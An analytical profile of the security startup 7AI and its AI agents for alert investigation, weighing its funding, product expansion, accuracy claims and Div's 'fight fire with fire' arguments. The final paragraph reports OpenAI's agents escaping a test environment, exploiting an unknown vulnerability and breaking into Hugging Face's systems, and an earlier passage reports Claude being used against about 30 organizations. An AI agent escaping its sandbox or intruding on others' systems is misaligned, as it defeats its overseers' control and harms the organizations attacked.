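After he left Cybereason in 2023, Div thought he would retire. He painted for two months and then found he couldn't continue, he told the trade publication CRN in Alspach's *7AI CEO Lior Div On Building Up A 'Generational Company'* (2026). He traces 7AI to a conversation that he and Yonatan Striem-Amit, his Cybereason co-founder, had with someone who was releasing ChatGPT to the public. The conversation was planned for 30 minutes and lasted three hours. Div doesn't name the person or give a date, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while he was still running Cybereason, so he may have had the idea for 7AI before he left.

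7AI dates its founding to 2024, and Div's launch post, *Hello, World. 7AI Emerges from Stealth. Here We Go* (2025), specifies February. But CTech's *Cybereason co-founders unveil new AI startup, raise $36 million in Seed funding* puts the founding at the end of 2023 and the start of development in February 2024. The venture firm Greylock reportedly invested in September 2023, at a valuation above $100 million, which suggests the company already existed by then. Div and Striem-Amit most likely set up 7AI in the second half of 2023 and now count from the month they started building.

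Greylock led 7AI's $36 million seed round, joined by CRV and Spark Capital, two early backers of Cybereason. The round became public in June 2024, when 7AI had no product to sell. The company launched its product in February 2025 and raised another $130 million that December at a reported valuation of $700 million. Index Ventures led that round, and the investment firm Blackstone joined as a new investor. Div called it the largest Series A (the first big round after seed funding) in the history of cybersecurity.

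### How the agents handle an alert

Suppose someone logs in to a contractor's account from an unfamiliar country, and the company's identity system raises an alert. One agent identifies the type of alert and sends it to agents that specialize in logins. These work in parallel, each with a narrow task and its own access to the company's security tools. One might look up where the contractor usually logs in, another check the contractor's laptop for malware, and a third search recent email for a phishing message that could have been used to steal the password.

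7AI's *What is an AI SOC agent?* explains that each agent chooses its next query based on the results of the last one. Older automation follows a script written in advance and hands anything unfamiliar back to a person. Cybereason's Malop was an earlier attempt to combine scattered signals into one case, but it relied mainly on Cybereason's own sensors, while 7AI's agents query whatever tools the customer already has.

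The system then combines the findings, estimates what else an intruder could have reached, and checks the result against the company's policies and people's roles. If the contractor has permission to work abroad, the login may be harmless. 7AI stores such knowledge in what it calls a context graph, a record of what is normal in one customer's environment, so the same alert can be serious at one company and harmless at another. According to 7AI's *Building a foundation for AI in security* (2026), its engineers fill in the graph at the start and each investigation adds to it. The graph also includes earlier verdicts, so a wrong one could mislead later investigations.

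At the end, an analyst sees the verdict and the main reason for it. The analyst can open any step to see the agent's task, the exact query, the reply and the conclusion, as 7AI's *Every alert, investigated to conclusion* describes. The system can recommend an action, such as disabling the account, or take it automatically, and it logs every action.

Div calls the work this replaces "non-human work," meaning repetitive, often boring but necessary tasks that he thinks companies should never have given to people. He defines human work as tasks that need strategy, creativity or a view of the whole situation. He wants analysts to move from "in the loop," where they handle each case, to "on the loop," where they supervise the agents.

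Div insists that 7AI's product is not about replacing people, but The Wall Street Journal described the company as "a startup replacing human cybersecurity analysts," a line 7AI reprints on its website. Zachary Kilpatrick, who runs 7AI's partnerships, was more blunt in his pitch to firms that manage security for other companies. "Every investigation an agent closes is an analyst-hour they don't staff," he said in MSSP Alert's *7AI launches federated SIEM and tools for building agentic security services*. An employer can use the saved hours to cut staff or to give analysts other work. DXC Technology, a large IT services company and 7AI's best-known customer, says it moved its junior analysts to more valuable work.

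### The 2026 expansion

In April 2026 Div said that 7AI was changing "from an investigation-only company to a full operating system" for security teams. He aimed to add detection, response and threat hunting by early June, according to CRN's *How 7AI Is Rebuilding The SOC Around Agentic AI*. 7AI (2026) launched a threat-hunting tool on schedule, on June 1. An analyst describes a suspected technique in plain language, and the agents plan and run the search. A second tool reads incoming reports about attackers' methods and starts an investigation when one is relevant to the customer.

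At the end of July, 7AI added detection with a product it calls Federated SIEM. A SIEM (security information and event management system) is a central store where a company collects its security records and runs the rules that raise alerts. It costs more as the company sends it more data. 7AI's version leaves the records where they are and sends the agents to them. Div said in IT Business Net's *7AI Launches Federated SIEM and 7AI Build* (2026) that three in five of the customers his company had talked to wanted to stop putting everything into the SIEM. MSSP Alert cautioned that scattered sources differ in format, permissions and speed, so customers will need a clear record of what each agent looked at.

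The date when 7AI shipped its response feature is harder to establish. Help Net Security's *7AI enables end-to-end autonomous security operations* covered an earlier announcement that promised agents that could isolate infected machines and block traffic within limits set by the customer. If that feature was in regular use, 7AI was not an "investigation-only company" in April. The feature now exists, but Adam Fletcher, chief security officer of Blackstone, a major customer, said on stage with Div in August 2026 that fully autonomous remediation wasn't ready yet, according to 7AI's *Black Hat 2026* (2026).

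7AI's main example of hunting is CRXfiltrate, a backdoor that its researchers found in the spring. It had operated for sixteen months, without any public warning, across about 60 internet domains connected to Chrome browser extensions. According to *Announcing Threat Hunt and Skills* (Burke, 2026), the research team worked out the technique and the new tool then searched customers' networks for it, which is the division of labor Div advertises. The case also shows why 7AI needed to expand, since an agent that investigates alerts can't respond to an attack that never raises one.

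### What the results measure

Div gave the best-known figures in *302 Days from Stealth to the Largest Cybersecurity Series A in History* (2025), where he wrote that the agents had processed more than 2.5 million alerts and completed over 650,000 investigations since the launch. The number of investigations passed 7 million by May 2026 and 9 million by July, and 7AI now puts it above 14 million. These numbers show that customers use the product a lot, but they don't measure how often its verdicts are right.

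Div also wrote that customers reported eliminating "up to 95-99%" of false positives. "Up to" suggests that this was the best case. 7AI omitted that qualification in May 2026, when it told SiliconANGLE that it had measured reductions of 95% to 99% across its customers' deployments (*7AI launches PLAID ELITE fully managed agentic security operations service*, 2026).

The most specific account from outside 7AI comes from Michael Baker, DXC's chief information security officer. He told CRN that 7AI had automated half the work DXC's security team used to do by hand, and that the team now picked up and sorted cases 80% faster. But DXC also sells services that use 7AI, so it gains from the product's reputation. Blackstone is both a customer and an investor. Their praise is still some evidence that the product works, because both companies rely on it to protect their own networks.

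The time savings look smaller when averaged over all investigations. 7AI said in July that nine million investigations had saved analysts more than a million hours, or about seven minutes each. Div wrote in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) that a person needs 30 minutes for an investigation on a good day, and often hours. Both claims can be true if analysts would have closed many of those alerts at a glance or never opened them. In that case, the usual saving is much smaller than the company's "from hours to minutes" implies.

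Div's revenue claims need more caution. He told CRN that 7AI "for sure" had the most revenue in its field but gave no number. In Alspach's interview, he recalled Cybereason having hundreds of millions of dollars in recurring revenue, while Calcalist put its peak revenue at about $100 million.

The biggest gap concerns real attacks that the agents wrongly dismiss. In an invented example, a company gets 1,000 alerts in a week, of which 10 come from real attacks and 990 are false positives. System A dismisses 970 of the false positives and passes all 10 attacks to a person. System B dismisses the same 970 false positives, but also 4 of the attacks. Both systems have removed 98% of the false positives, and B may look slightly better to the customer because it leaves less to read. Their overall accuracy is also nearly the same, at 98% for A and 97.6% for B.

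According to 7AI's website, its system passed 193 of the 6,119 alerts in one environment, about 3%, to a person over one week. How good that result is depends on how many of the other 5,926 were real attacks. A customer could check by having analysts review a random sample of dismissed alerts, or by staging attacks and counting how many the agents caught. Elastic, a rival, reports that its AI verdicts are 92% correct, up from 60%. That figure is more useful than a count of investigations, but it doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks either.

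Div accepts the principle. In 7AI's August 2026 post *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*, he argues that an agent that handles a million alerts has failed if it is wrong about the one that matters. He says that senior analysts at customers re-ran the agents' investigations for weeks, looking for mistakes, and trusted the agents with more when they found none. Blackstone similarly tested whether a human analyst would have reached the same decision. Comparing agents with analysts is a sensible check, though it can't reveal attacks that both overlook. 7AI's announcements don't include how often the two agree.

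### "Fight fire with fire"

Div made his case in two essays in February 2026 and the post in August. He sells the remedy he recommends, so his argument needs support from people who don't sell it.

He begins with the attackers, who he says have plenty of money and will be the first to use any powerful technology. In *The Cyber AI Parity Window* (2026), he concedes that AI hasn't created new categories of attack, but says it speeds up existing ones and lets many more people use methods that once required a government. His strongest example is an operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organizations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only four to six decisions.

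Next he argues that existing defenses won't be enough. He cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to others on the network. An analyst who needs half an hour at best will usually be too late. The average covers criminal break-ins in general, so it doesn't show that AI made the attackers this fast. But the gap between attackers' speed and analysts' speed matters whatever its cause, and it is the best argument for a product like 7AI's.

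In the hopeful part of the essay, Div claims that attackers and defenders now have the same AI. He contrasts this with Snake, a Russian spying tool that operated for at least six years before researchers exposed it in 2014. He says no government kept AI secret for years, so defenders got it at the same time as attackers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Snake was a particular weapon, while AI is a general technology that attackers can still use to build secret weapons. Having the same model doesn't let defenders see what attackers have built with it.

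Equal access to AI also doesn't mean attackers and defenders can use it the same way, as Div himself pointed out in his August post. "Attackers get to gamble on AI. Defenders have to trust it," he wrote. An attacker can run agents freely and keep whatever works, but a defender has to answer for every conclusion.

By then Div had also taken up an argument by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that defenders have a limited time to use the most capable models before attackers can get open-weight equivalents, which anyone can download and run. That would give defenders a short head start rather than parity. In October a headline in 7AI's *Ideas, proof, and field notes* put the lag at four months. Div says customers came to trust autonomous investigation in months, rather than the years he had expected. Even at that pace, a careful company could still be testing when the head start ended.

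He also cites IBM's finding that organizations using AI and automation extensively had breach costs $1.88 million lower than those using none. Those organizations may also have had more money, better staff or better-organized networks, so the difference isn't necessarily due to AI.

### Objections and replies

In May 2026, the CyberScoop podcast episode *Can specialized security survive Daybreak and Mythos?* raised with Div the objection that AI agents may only keep pace with attackers rather than close the gap. His August post contains an answer. Faster investigation was never the goal, he says. Once agents have handled the routine cases, he says, they can study the results and recommend better detection rules, while analysts hunt for and prevent attacks.

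That would be an improvement, but it doesn't address how fast attackers can find new ways in. The security veterans Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Defenders can search for flaws too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that seven teams in a US government competition found 54 new vulnerabilities with four hours of computing. Someone still has to fix each flaw and install the fix, and 7AI's agents mainly help after an attacker has started exploiting one.

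If AI hasn't created new categories of attack, as Div concedes, established precautions should still help. A company that has neglected them may gain more from putting them in place than from buying agents, although a short-staffed team might need the agents to free up time for that work.

Mike Nichols, who runs the security business at Elastic, disputes the goal of an autonomous security operations center (SOC). Three weeks after Div appeared on CyberScoop's podcast *Safe Mode*, Nichols was a guest on an episode called "Why the autonomous SOC is the wrong goal." Div doesn't defend full autonomy either. He and Fletcher agreed in August that a SOC with no humans in it was still unproven, and he told Alspach's colleagues that "you always want to trust people." The practical disagreement is about how closely people can supervise. People on the loop can't read nearly 6,000 closed cases a week,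 so their oversight depends on which ones they check.

Competition from AI companies may be 7AI's hardest business problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have entered cyber defense with programs called Daybreak and Glasswing. Div argues in IT Business Net that a generic AI tool can judge whether an alert looks suspicious in isolation, but lacks information about the customer's staff, policies and past cases. Elastic raised its accuracy from 60% to 92% without changing models, by giving its agents more information about rules, users and earlier cases, which supports his point about context. But Elastic did this with its own tools, which suggests that 7AI's rivals can supply context too. Div also cites OpenAI's use of AI to sort almost all of its own initial alerts as proof that the technology is ready, but this also shows that a capable customer could build its own system.

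The field is already crowded. Mark Thornberry of GuidePoint Security, which sells 7AI's product, said so in Alspach's *7AI Launches First Formal Channel Program To Drive Agentic SOC With Partners* (2026), and Fletcher said the companies in it can be hard to tell apart. Div still hopes to build a company the size of CrowdStrike, the rival that outgrew Cybereason.

Div's 2026 essays discuss AI mainly as a weapon for attackers and a tool for defenders, and they propose no regulation. 7AI's blog index lists one post under public policy, an October 2024 piece on what a White House memorandum on AI meant for cybersecurity. The index doesn't name the post's author.

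Div came closest to addressing the wider risks in August, when he wrote about an accident at OpenAI. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, exploited an unknown vulnerability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Div took this as evidence of what attackers will soon be able to do and of how ready agents are for security work. The accident is also a reason to be careful about giving any agents, including 7AI's, broad access to a company's network.
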